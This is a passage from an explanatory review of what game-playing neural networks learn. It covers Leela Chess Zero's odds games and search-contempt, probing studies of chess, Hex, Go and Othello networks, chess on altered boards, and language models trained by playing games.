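| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Leela did worse with the ordinary search at 20,000 positions than at 800, but with search-contempt it kept improving as the number of positions increased. Joshi reports that search-contempt also improved the odds versions by about 150 Elo points against people online.

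### Results against strong players

The table gives Leela's score in points, counting a draw as half a point. The times are for the human players, with the seconds added after each move. Leela usually moved within a second or two.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (ordinary network) | David Navara | Various fast games | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Various fast games | 9.5 of 14 |
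| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |

The special training seems to have helped a lot. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Navara beat the ordinary network with contempt, while Liang lost to a specially trained one nine months later. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports a similarly one-sided result against Lenderman. All these matches took place before the odds versions used search-contempt.

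Human players do better with more time. Benjamin, a former US champion, had an hour for each game and won two, lost one and drew five, according to a post by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in the same discussion. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at rook odds, strong players perform about 600 Elo points better in slow games than in three-minute ones. But Leela can also win when its opponents have plenty of time. The players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes and an extra rook, and Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Their average rating was 2166, about that of a strong club player, but against the nine who held titles Leela won nine games, drew five and lost three.

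The largest handicap in the table comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, and the project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Strong players tried for several days, but only Xiong, whose blitz rating is among the highest in the world, succeeded.

### A transformer with two ratings

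Unsound moves that beat people don't always come from knowledge of people. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on positions from 10 million human games to predict how Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, would rate each legal move. The trained network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead. On the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299.

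Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to make progress in won positions because it rates many winning moves as equally good. The researchers had partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves. Second, the two ratings may be hard to compare because most people on Lichess rarely play programs. Third, programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

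Elo ratings depend only on results within a group, so the ratings of two groups that seldom play each other can stop being comparable. The paper's figures suggest this happened. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, had a rating of just 2713 against programs. Xiong's Lichess blitz rating is above 2850, but Stockfish would be the heavy favourite in a match between them. A rating of 2299 among programs therefore probably means much stronger play than the same rating among people, and the gap of 596 points can't all be due to exploitation.

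Tactical mistakes probably explain some of the rest. Chess masters who reviewed the games for Ruoss and colleagues found that the network played "optimistically", preferring moves that set difficult problems even when they were not objectively correct. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game against a person, it sacrificed a piece unsoundly, and the opponent made a mistake six moves later.

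This looks like Leela's play at odds, but the transformer was trained to copy Stockfish's ratings, which do not depend on the opponent, and was never rewarded for setting traps. In another game, it gave up a rook for a knight in a position it rated as better for Black, but its evaluation reversed on the next move because it had misjudged the position. It chose its unsound moves because their refutations are hard to see, and they may work against people for the same reason.

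### What separates Leela from scholar's mate

Scholar's mate is usually the first trap beginners learn. White advances the king's pawn two squares, brings out the queen and a bishop, and aims both at the pawn beside Black's king. If Black overlooks the threat, White gives checkmate on the fourth move. Black can defend easily by attacking the queen with a pawn and then bringing out a knight to block the queen's path. White is not losing, but has moved the queen twice while Black has brought out pieces. A beginner can win many games this way by memorising four moves, without knowing what to do if the trap fails.

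Leela plays on when an opponent avoids its traps, and the queen-for-knight games it lost lasted more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman (2026) says in *Queen for Knight challenge* that simple tactics decided some of Leela's wins, while others came from several small errors by its opponent. The project also notes that nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%. But the score measures how little a player's moves reduce their winning chances, so anyone who starts a rook ahead and stays ahead will score highly.

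Leela does much less to adapt to the person it is playing. Kaufman says that the program has no information about who its opponent is or how much time they have left. The developers chose the knight-odds settings for an imagined grandmaster playing fairly fast games. After Benjamin won the first two games, a good human player would have adjusted alone, but Leela's developers made the adjustment for it. They concluded that Benjamin was seeing more than their imagined opponent and raised the search from 20,000 positions to 30,000.

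The same limitation makes Leela score worse against weak players. It often allows an early draw by repetition, which is a good result when it is a rook down against a grandmaster but a poor one against an amateur it would probably beat. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted games in which he closed the position and moved his king back and forth between two squares. In one game, he did this for most of 60 moves while Leela shuffled its own pieces, and the game ended in a draw. He lost most of his 14 games but drew five.

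Whether Leela plays soundly when it needs to depends on the version. Once the opponent's mistakes have made the position equal, an unsound move can throw away a draw or a win. Joshi gives an example from ordinary chess, where search-contempt played against itself with a limit of only five visits. White had an equal position and a good rook move, but pushed a pawn instead. The network initially evaluated the new position as equal too, but deeper analysis rated it at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

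The developers have since made the search more careful by devoting part of it to ordinary analysis, to prevent blunders, and by examining more positions once Leela is no longer losing. The queen-odds network would still be a poor choice for a normal game. According to notune, it rates the starting position without its queen as completely equal, which may be a fair forecast of results against the opponents it trained on but badly understates the queen's value.

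Even so, Leela's traps require far more knowledge than scholar's mate does. A player who sets traps in unfamiliar positions must judge which replies will tempt the opponent, how to punish them, and how bad the position will be if the opponent finds the right move. The first judgement requires knowledge of the opponent, while the other two require knowledge of chess.

### Has Leela learned only the statistics of human error?

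A sceptic could say that Leela's odds networks have learned only how often people make mistakes in certain kinds of position. The developers trained them against networks that imitate human play, including its mistakes, so a network could learn that a particular pawn structure leads to wins without learning anything about why.

Joshi's results count against the strongest form of this objection. Search-contempt lets Leela analyse further without assuming that its opponent will see further too. Analysing 20,000 positions instead of 100 raised its win rate from 37% to 82%. The extra analysis should have added little if predicting mistakes were enough, but Leela also needed it to find out which mistakes it could exploit. Winning Blum and Dutz's six-move game likewise took more than foreseeing the opponent's moves.

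The networks also do well against people who differ from their training opponents. The queen-odds network described by notune learned from games against Maia1900, which imitates players rated about 1900. Yet Kaufman reported in January 2025 that LeelaQueenOdds had won 338, drawn 50 and lost 58 one-minute games against players whose Lichess ratings at that speed were above 3000. This is only moderately good evidence, because strong players in one-minute games may make the same mistakes that weaker players make with more time.

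A better test would have Leela give odds to an engine whose mistakes don't resemble human ones. If a special network still outperformed an ordinary one, it must have learned something about playing with fewer pieces as well as about people. Kaufman says the special networks are clearly better at odds even against traditional engines, though probably by a smaller margin. He gives no figures for those games.

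The objection is more convincing when applied to the networks alone. Much of the analysis that makes a trap work comes from the search, and the developers chose how fallible the opponent is in that search. A human coach also learns from experience which mistakes people make, but can usually explain why a bad move is tempting and predict who will fall for it. Leela's results don't show whether its networks contain anything like that explanation or just many patterns that tend to precede mistakes.

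## Chess, Hex and Othello networks: concepts and altered boards

Leela's results in odds games aren't enough to establish what its networks have learned. Unlike Nim, chess has no known winning rule to check its moves against. Researchers can instead look inside a network for the concepts that good players use, or change the board or the rules and see whether the network still plays sensibly. Neither test depends on who the opponent is.

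### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents the bishop pair, which means having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. The researcher can train a probe:

1. Label thousands of positions according to whether the player to move has the bishop pair.
2. Run each position through the network and record its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.
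3. Train a simple model, the probe, to predict the label from those numbers. The network itself does not change.
4. Test the probe on new positions.

Most probes are linear. They compute w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and turn the result into a prediction. Researchers keep probes simple because the board contains enough information to compute any concept defined on it, so a powerful probe could do that computation itself. A linear probe succeeds only if the network has put the information in an easily readable form.

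Even a linear probe needs controls. If a probe trained on the raw board does just as well as one trained on the network's activations, the network has added nothing. If the probe can also predict random labels, it is flexible enough to fit almost anything.

A probe may detect a concept that plays no part in choosing the network's moves. The network might compute it as a by-product, or later layers might not use it. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the move changes, or at least check whether the network can use the concept in play.

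### AlphaZero's chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for concepts that chess programmers had already defined. Some were scores from the engine Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 others covered features such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many stages of the network's training. AlphaZero learned entirely from self-play, so it could not have picked up the concepts by copying people.

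Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the raw board. Many of them emerged at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run produced much the same pattern. The researchers also used the concepts to predict how AlphaZero evaluated positions. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later. The probes reconstructed most concepts imperfectly, and McGrath and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, not causes.

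Probe scores may also be a poor guide to how well a network plays. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared a strong amateur-level Go network trained to imitate human games with the much stronger ELF OpenGo, which learned through self-play. They trained probes to predict which Go terms a human reviewer would use when commenting on a position. The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the terms.

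Tomlin and colleagues also probed for four patterns on the board, including eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive. The average score was 0.96 for the imitator and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet Wang and colleagues report that people have used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo. A network can evidently represent eyes well in ordinary games and still misjudge whether a ring of stones is alive.

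### Hex: recognising a pattern and using it

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. One tries to build a chain from top to bottom, the other from left to right, and pieces never move. Beginners soon learn the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour are separated by two empty cells that both pieces touch. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the opponent can't stop the pieces from being connected.

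Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style program on nine such concepts by probing its network and by watching it play. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. For example, a probe with 90% accuracy on real boards and 65% on scrambled ones would have a final score of 25 percentage points.

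The playing tests used 100 boards per concept, each set up so that the outcome depended on whether the program used the concept. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and the program wins if it fills the other and loses if it doesn't. By the end of training, the program could use every concept that helps a player connect pieces.

It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected these concepts less clearly than the others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move when it would win or lose anyway. If so, the wasted moves are better evidence of what training rewarded than of what the program could have learned.

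The program began to improve on the playing tests before its probe scores rose. Apparently its search found how to use the patterns first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. A probe of the network alone could therefore miss something that the whole program can do. The study did not test whether the program misplayed particular boards because it failed to recognise a concept on them.

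### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes like these can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test for one by checking whether another player can learn it and use it to solve a task. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns associated with its plans, then kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from.

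Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts. In one, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four chose its preferred moves more often than before.

A before-and-after comparison of four people can't rule out ordinary practice as the cause of their improvement. Even if the concepts did transfer, they could have been about an opponent rather than the game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong human player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the games of KataGo's adversary, but what he learned was mostly about KataGo.

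### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela normally searches before it moves, but its network plays strong chess without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network itself considers future moves. They used puzzles whose single best line consists of a move by the player, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

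They changed each position slightly so that the network's answer changed, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of immediate move. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the immediate move, and disabling this link made the network less likely to choose correctly. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy. The first two experiments altered the network's activity, so they are evidence that the network uses this information as well as containing it.

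Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

Even when this look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, this gave the correct move at a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solved.

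The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones, and disabling the same link again made the correct move less likely. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the result rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

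The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to prefer safe play. They adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4% but also caused some new mistakes.

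A wrong move is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network failed to find the right one. The network had computed the solution, but a tendency that usually produces good moves led it to play something else. People do something similar when they see a sacrifice but don't trust it enough to play it.

### The board inside an Othello network

Chess networks receive the position directly, but OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which player owns each disc.

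Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Predicting random moves doesn't require good strategy, so OthelloGPT can show whether a network has learned how Othello works, but not whether it has learned how to win.

The researchers could recover the board from the network's activations, but their best probes were nonlinear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the worry that such probes may have worked out the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry by showing that a linear probe was enough when the discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white.

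*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result with a stricter control. A probe might guess much of the board just from knowing who placed the disc on each square, so the study calculated how well a probe could do with only that information. The linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.99 and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so the network must be keeping track of when discs change colour.

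The network also uses the board to choose moves. When researchers edited its activations as if a disc had changed colour, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even if no real game could produce that board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but argues that calling this a "world model" doesn't by itself establish any broader understanding.

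The network's grasp of the rules is good but imperfect. Its top choice was legal in 99.94% of the positions in the recheck. But Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, to about 7% near the end. When they gave it games containing illegal moves, linear probes on its activations could detect those moves and distinguish between using an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn.

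### Chess on unfamiliar boards

Altering the board can show whether a network's knowledge carries over to positions it hasn't seen. Researchers tested this in Pong with the altered Atari games, but chess lets them separate knowing the rules from choosing good moves. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves without searching. The program didn't prevent it from choosing illegal moves.

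The researchers removed positions from the training data if a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise when pawns promote, but they made up less than 0.5% of the data. They then tested the network on these kinds of position and on stranger ones. The last row of the table covers artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

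| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Games with too many of one piece | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Games with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
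| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good ones. With many knights and rooks on the board, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but almost none were among Stockfish's top choices. In all four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, the network moved a piece that was shielding its own king from check.

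Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of quality because some positions, especially starting positions, have many good moves. So the network's low score in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, doesn't mean that it opened badly. Mészáros and colleagues therefore also had it play whole games against weakened versions of Stockfish. It ranked between the level 2 and level 3 versions in ordinary chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960.

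On Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in both games, 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces makes them play worse too, while Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games. Changing the board tests a policy independently of its opponent only if the researcher judges the moves themselves rather than the results of games.

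The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last in a tournament against weakened versions of an engine designed for chess variants. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, apparently because capturing pieces is useful in both standard chess and Horde. Its failure is only weak evidence of poor strategy, because it had no information that Black's goal had changed.

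### Do chess concepts survive in Chess960?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of test by probing a network on altered boards. The network was the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to predict Stockfish's ratings. Experts chose 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on the Chess960 ones.

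Probe accuracy fell for every concept. With the most accurate type of probe, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. But across the concepts and the three types of probe they tried, the drops range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

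The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports, because the network's concept may have transferred even though the probe didn't. A probe trained on ordinary chess positions might rely partly on features that usually accompany a knight outpost in those positions. New probes trained on Chess960 positions didn't solve the problem and were often even less accurate. The network may represent the concepts less clearly in Chess960, but these probes also had far fewer training examples.

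Concepts were easiest to read in the early layers and harder in the later ones, where accuracy typically fell to 50–65%. The researchers see this as the network moving away from human ways of thinking. However, the early layers are closest to the raw board, so high accuracy there may partly reflect the input. The later layers may also discard information that isn't needed to choose a move.

### Othello with several sets of rules

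In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on random games from two versions of Othello at once, without labelling which version each game came from. In one variant, trapping a line of discs changes the colour of only the two at its ends, whereas in ordinary Othello the whole line changes. The same moves can therefore be legal in both games but produce different boards.

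Networks trained on two versions of Othello predicted legal moves almost as well as networks trained on one. When the researchers edited a network's internal board using a probe trained on one version, its predictions for the other version changed almost as much as they did with that version's own probe, so the networks did not have separate representations of the two boards. When one version was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, the network represented both boards in the same way, apart from a single rotation of its activations.

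A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers seems to detect which rules apply. Chawla and colleagues tested this by giving the network openings that fitted both games and looking at moves that would be legal in only one. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, 48% initially went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Adjusting the components in one direction raised this share to 68%, and the opposite adjustment lowered it to 1%.

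The network was less flexible with a variant that differs more from ordinary Othello. In this variant, trapped discs disappear and players can place a disc next to any of their own. Random games rarely fit both sets of rules for long, so a sequence that still fit both after a dozen moves almost certainly came from ordinary Othello. The network treated such sequences as ordinary Othello, and probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%.

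These experiments show that one network can apply different rules to a shared representation of the board. The network had trained on millions of games of each kind, so the results don't show whether it could adapt to rules it had never seen.

### A model of the game or a collection of local rules?

Researchers disagree about whether networks like OthelloGPT have a model of the game or only a large collection of local rules. Beckmann and Queloz think OthelloGPT has a model, so they use it as their main example of the middle tier of understanding. The successful edits support their view, as does *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), which finds that the directions representing different squares share a structure instead of being 64 unrelated sets of labels.

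By contrast, Lin and colleagues describe OthelloGPT as "a bag of heuristics". They found a neuron that responds to a particular kind of trapping move and updates the discs the move affects. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) summarises what each neuron responds to as a set of conditions on the board. Many neurons, mostly in the fifth and sixth layers, respond to trapped lines.

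These findings are compatible, because a network could use many local rules to track the board accurately. Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model". Chawla and colleagues use it for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually means a simulator that predicts what happens next. OthelloGPT clearly has a world model in the first, weaker sense.

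It matters more whether the local rules cover every case. KataGo seems to have a procedure that evaluates nearly all groups of stones correctly but fails on groups that form a ring. A network with a general model of Othello should treat a board the same way however the players reached it, and should still predict legal moves in games unlike those it trained on. If a network has only local rules, its errors should cluster around rare patterns, and disabling a few neurons should stop it from handling one kind of line without affecting the rest of its play.

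Vafa and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. According to Cao and colleagues, this version would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Most plausibly, the random games forced the network to track the board, while the championship games let it predict moves from patterns common among strong players. If so, neither side is right about Othello networks in general.

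### What these tests would predict for an exploiter

No published study seems to have probed an adversarial policy for concepts. The closest work has mostly examined the victims. Gleave and colleagues found that activity in the victims' networks became very unusual when the victims played the adversary. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo with a version trained to resist the cyclic attack, and found that this training had mainly changed the few channels that distinguish a complete ring from a broken one.

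Wang and colleagues examined one output of the adversary's own network, its estimate of its chance of winning. KataGo's estimate is overconfident and sometimes swings wildly near the end of a game, whereas the adversary's is less confident and changes much more slowly. This suggests that the adversary tracks the progress of the trap better than KataGo does, but it doesn't show which features of the board the adversary relies on.

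A probe should find few game concepts in a policy that only repeats a winning habit, such as the one that beat the scripted Ryu. In KataGo's adversary, it should find some concepts more easily than others, because the adversary's attack depends on whether a ring is complete and how close it is to capture, and less on the details of an ordinary fight. An exploiter trained from a copy of a strong player would be harder to judge. It might still contain all of that player's concepts without using them, so researchers would have to alter its activations and see whether its moves changed.

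Researchers could also test whether the adversary's network has learned about its opponent by training a probe to predict, from the network's activations, whether KataGo will defend its ring on the next move. As a control, they could train the same probe on a Go network that has never played KataGo. If the probe did clearly better on the adversary's network, they could edit that network's activations to indicate that KataGo was about to defend. An adversary that used this prediction should then capture the ring at once if it could. A negative result would be less informative, because the adversary can run KataGo's network during its search and may never have needed to learn KataGo's replies.

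On an altered board, an exploiter's moves should get worse faster than a sound player's. Its win rate might not fall, however, because the change may weaken its opponent just as much. Rating each move with a strong engine avoids this problem but would underrate Leela in odds games, where it plays some unsound moves by design.

A better test would change the board so that the exploit no longer works but the opponent behaves as before. In Pommerman, for example, a researcher could open an escape route beside SimpleAgent and see whether the policy still moves to its usual blocking position.

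## Language models trained by playing games

A Pong network or a Go program produces only moves, so researchers have to use its play and internal activity to infer what it has learned. With a language model, they can also ask it to state the rules, predict its opponent's next move and explain its own, then compare the answers with how it plays. They can therefore directly test its ability to explain, which Hills counts as one sign of understanding, as do Thórisson and colleagues.

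Asking the model for the rules reveals little in most experiments, because the prompt already contains them. Its predictions and explanations are more informative, but they can be wrong even when it plays well.

### Self-play or a fixed opponent

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, the model reads the rules and the position, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. An invalid answer loses the game immediately. The paper also tested the models on Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi, three harder games that none of them had trained on.

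Most of the models learned through self-play, but one learned tic-tac-toe against a search program that ran 100 simulations before each move, and another learned Kuhn poker against an equilibrium strategy. The experiment therefore compares self-play with training against fairly strong fixed opponents, not weak ones.

In the table, 0 is the worst result the researchers observed and 100 is the best possible in theory. Where two numbers appear, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second. In Hanabi, the model plays with a copy of itself.

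| Test game | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed opponent | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 76.2 / 15.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc poker | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 0 / 0 |
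| Larger Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

The model trained against the search program had the best tic-tac-toe scores, but it was tested against the same program. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, it averaged 0.76 when moving first, compared with 0.51 for the self-play model. When the search program ran 1,000 simulations instead of 100, the model trained against it averaged −0.38 and the self-play model averaged −0.28. So part of its success came from exploiting the weaker version. When moving second, however, it averaged −0.16 against both versions, while the self-play model averaged −0.36 and −0.38, so it had apparently also learned to defend better.

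Neither model had mastered the game. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, so any average below zero means that the model made mistakes.

The results on unfamiliar games mostly favour self-play, but some are hard to interpret. A player wins or loses at least one chip on every hand of Kuhn poker, so luck typically shifts an average over 1,000 hands by 0.03 chips or more. The two models trained on Kuhn poker differed at that game by only about 0.01 chips a hand, too little to show which was better. In Mini Hanabi, the self-play tic-tac-toe model lost about 10% of its games by writing too much, and a version trained with no penalty for long answers lost 20% that way and scored 38 instead of 50, so the gap in Hanabi may partly reflect long answers. Connect Four provides the clearest evidence that the fixed-opponent model's skill carried over less well.

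The second fixed-opponent model failed at games other than Kuhn poker, losing every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A player choosing legal moves at random would almost certainly draw some games of tic-tac-toe, so the model was most likely giving invalid answers, perhaps by responding to every game as if it were Kuhn poker. It had not lost its general abilities, since it could still solve 86% of the problems in a standard set of maths questions, compared with 88% before training. If it was giving invalid answers, its losses are weak evidence of what it knew about Connect Four.

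Playing against an equilibrium opponent may also have been poor training. Against such an opponent, several of a player's options earn the same on average. For example, a player who moves first with the lowest card in Kuhn poker does equally well by bluffing or passing, so training on the results of such games does little to favor either choice.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that self-play is essential for learning policies that generalise. Two comparisons can't support so strong a conclusion, and their figures partly contradict it. On seven sets of maths and general-knowledge questions, the tic-tac-toe model trained against the fixed opponent averaged 65.9%, while the one trained by self-play averaged 63.5%.

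### Other ways of training

SPIRAL, another method from 2025, also trains language models through self-play, but only on zero-sum games. When Yuan and colleagues tested a SPIRAL model, it averaged 63.8% on the same questions, compared with 60.7% for the untrained model. But when moving first, it lost 0.30 chips a hand at Kuhn poker, compared with 0.15 for the untrained model, and 0.87 at Leduc poker, compared with 0.63. These measurements come from a competing team, but they suggest that self-play can improve reasoning in one area without improving play in another.

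Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on all three of their games using SPIRAL's way of dividing credit for a result among the moves. It scored 6 at both Leduc poker and the larger version of Hanabi. A model trained on the same games with their own method scored 55 and 37. Both models learned through self-play, so the choice of opponent can't explain the difference.

Fixed opponents may be less of a problem if there are several of them. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against search programs, random players and players with favourite patterns. The model played three games in a row against the same opponent, without being told which, and wrote a short reflection after each game. Training rewarded it mainly for the result of the last game, so it could use the first two to look for weaknesses.

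This model reached a draw rate of 100% at tic-tac-toe against a search program with 1,000 simulations, which it had not faced in training. That figure may overstate the model's skill, because the study's main measure counts a success if the model succeeds at least once in a series of attempts. The result still contrasts with that of Yuan and colleagues' models, which lost more games than they won against a search of the same size. In Exploding Kittens, too, the policies that played more games against fixed opponents did well against opponents from outside their training. In Big 2, however, training against a single scripted opponent produced worse results than self-play against the current policy.

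### What models represent, say and do

A language model's description of its opponent can differ from the information in its internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this in three open language models with no special training in games. The models played repeated two-choice games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. To measure what the paper calls the models' beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent chose each action, from a model's activity just before it chose a move. They also asked the model the same question in words.

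The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe. As a control, they trained a simple predictor on the information stated in the prompt. It estimated how often the opponent chose each action almost as well as the probe did, but was near chance at identifying the opponent's type. The models had evidently computed something about the opponent's type that a linear probe could not have computed from the prompt.

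These internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, became less accurate when the answer required several steps of reasoning, and drifted further from a correct use of the evidence as games went on.

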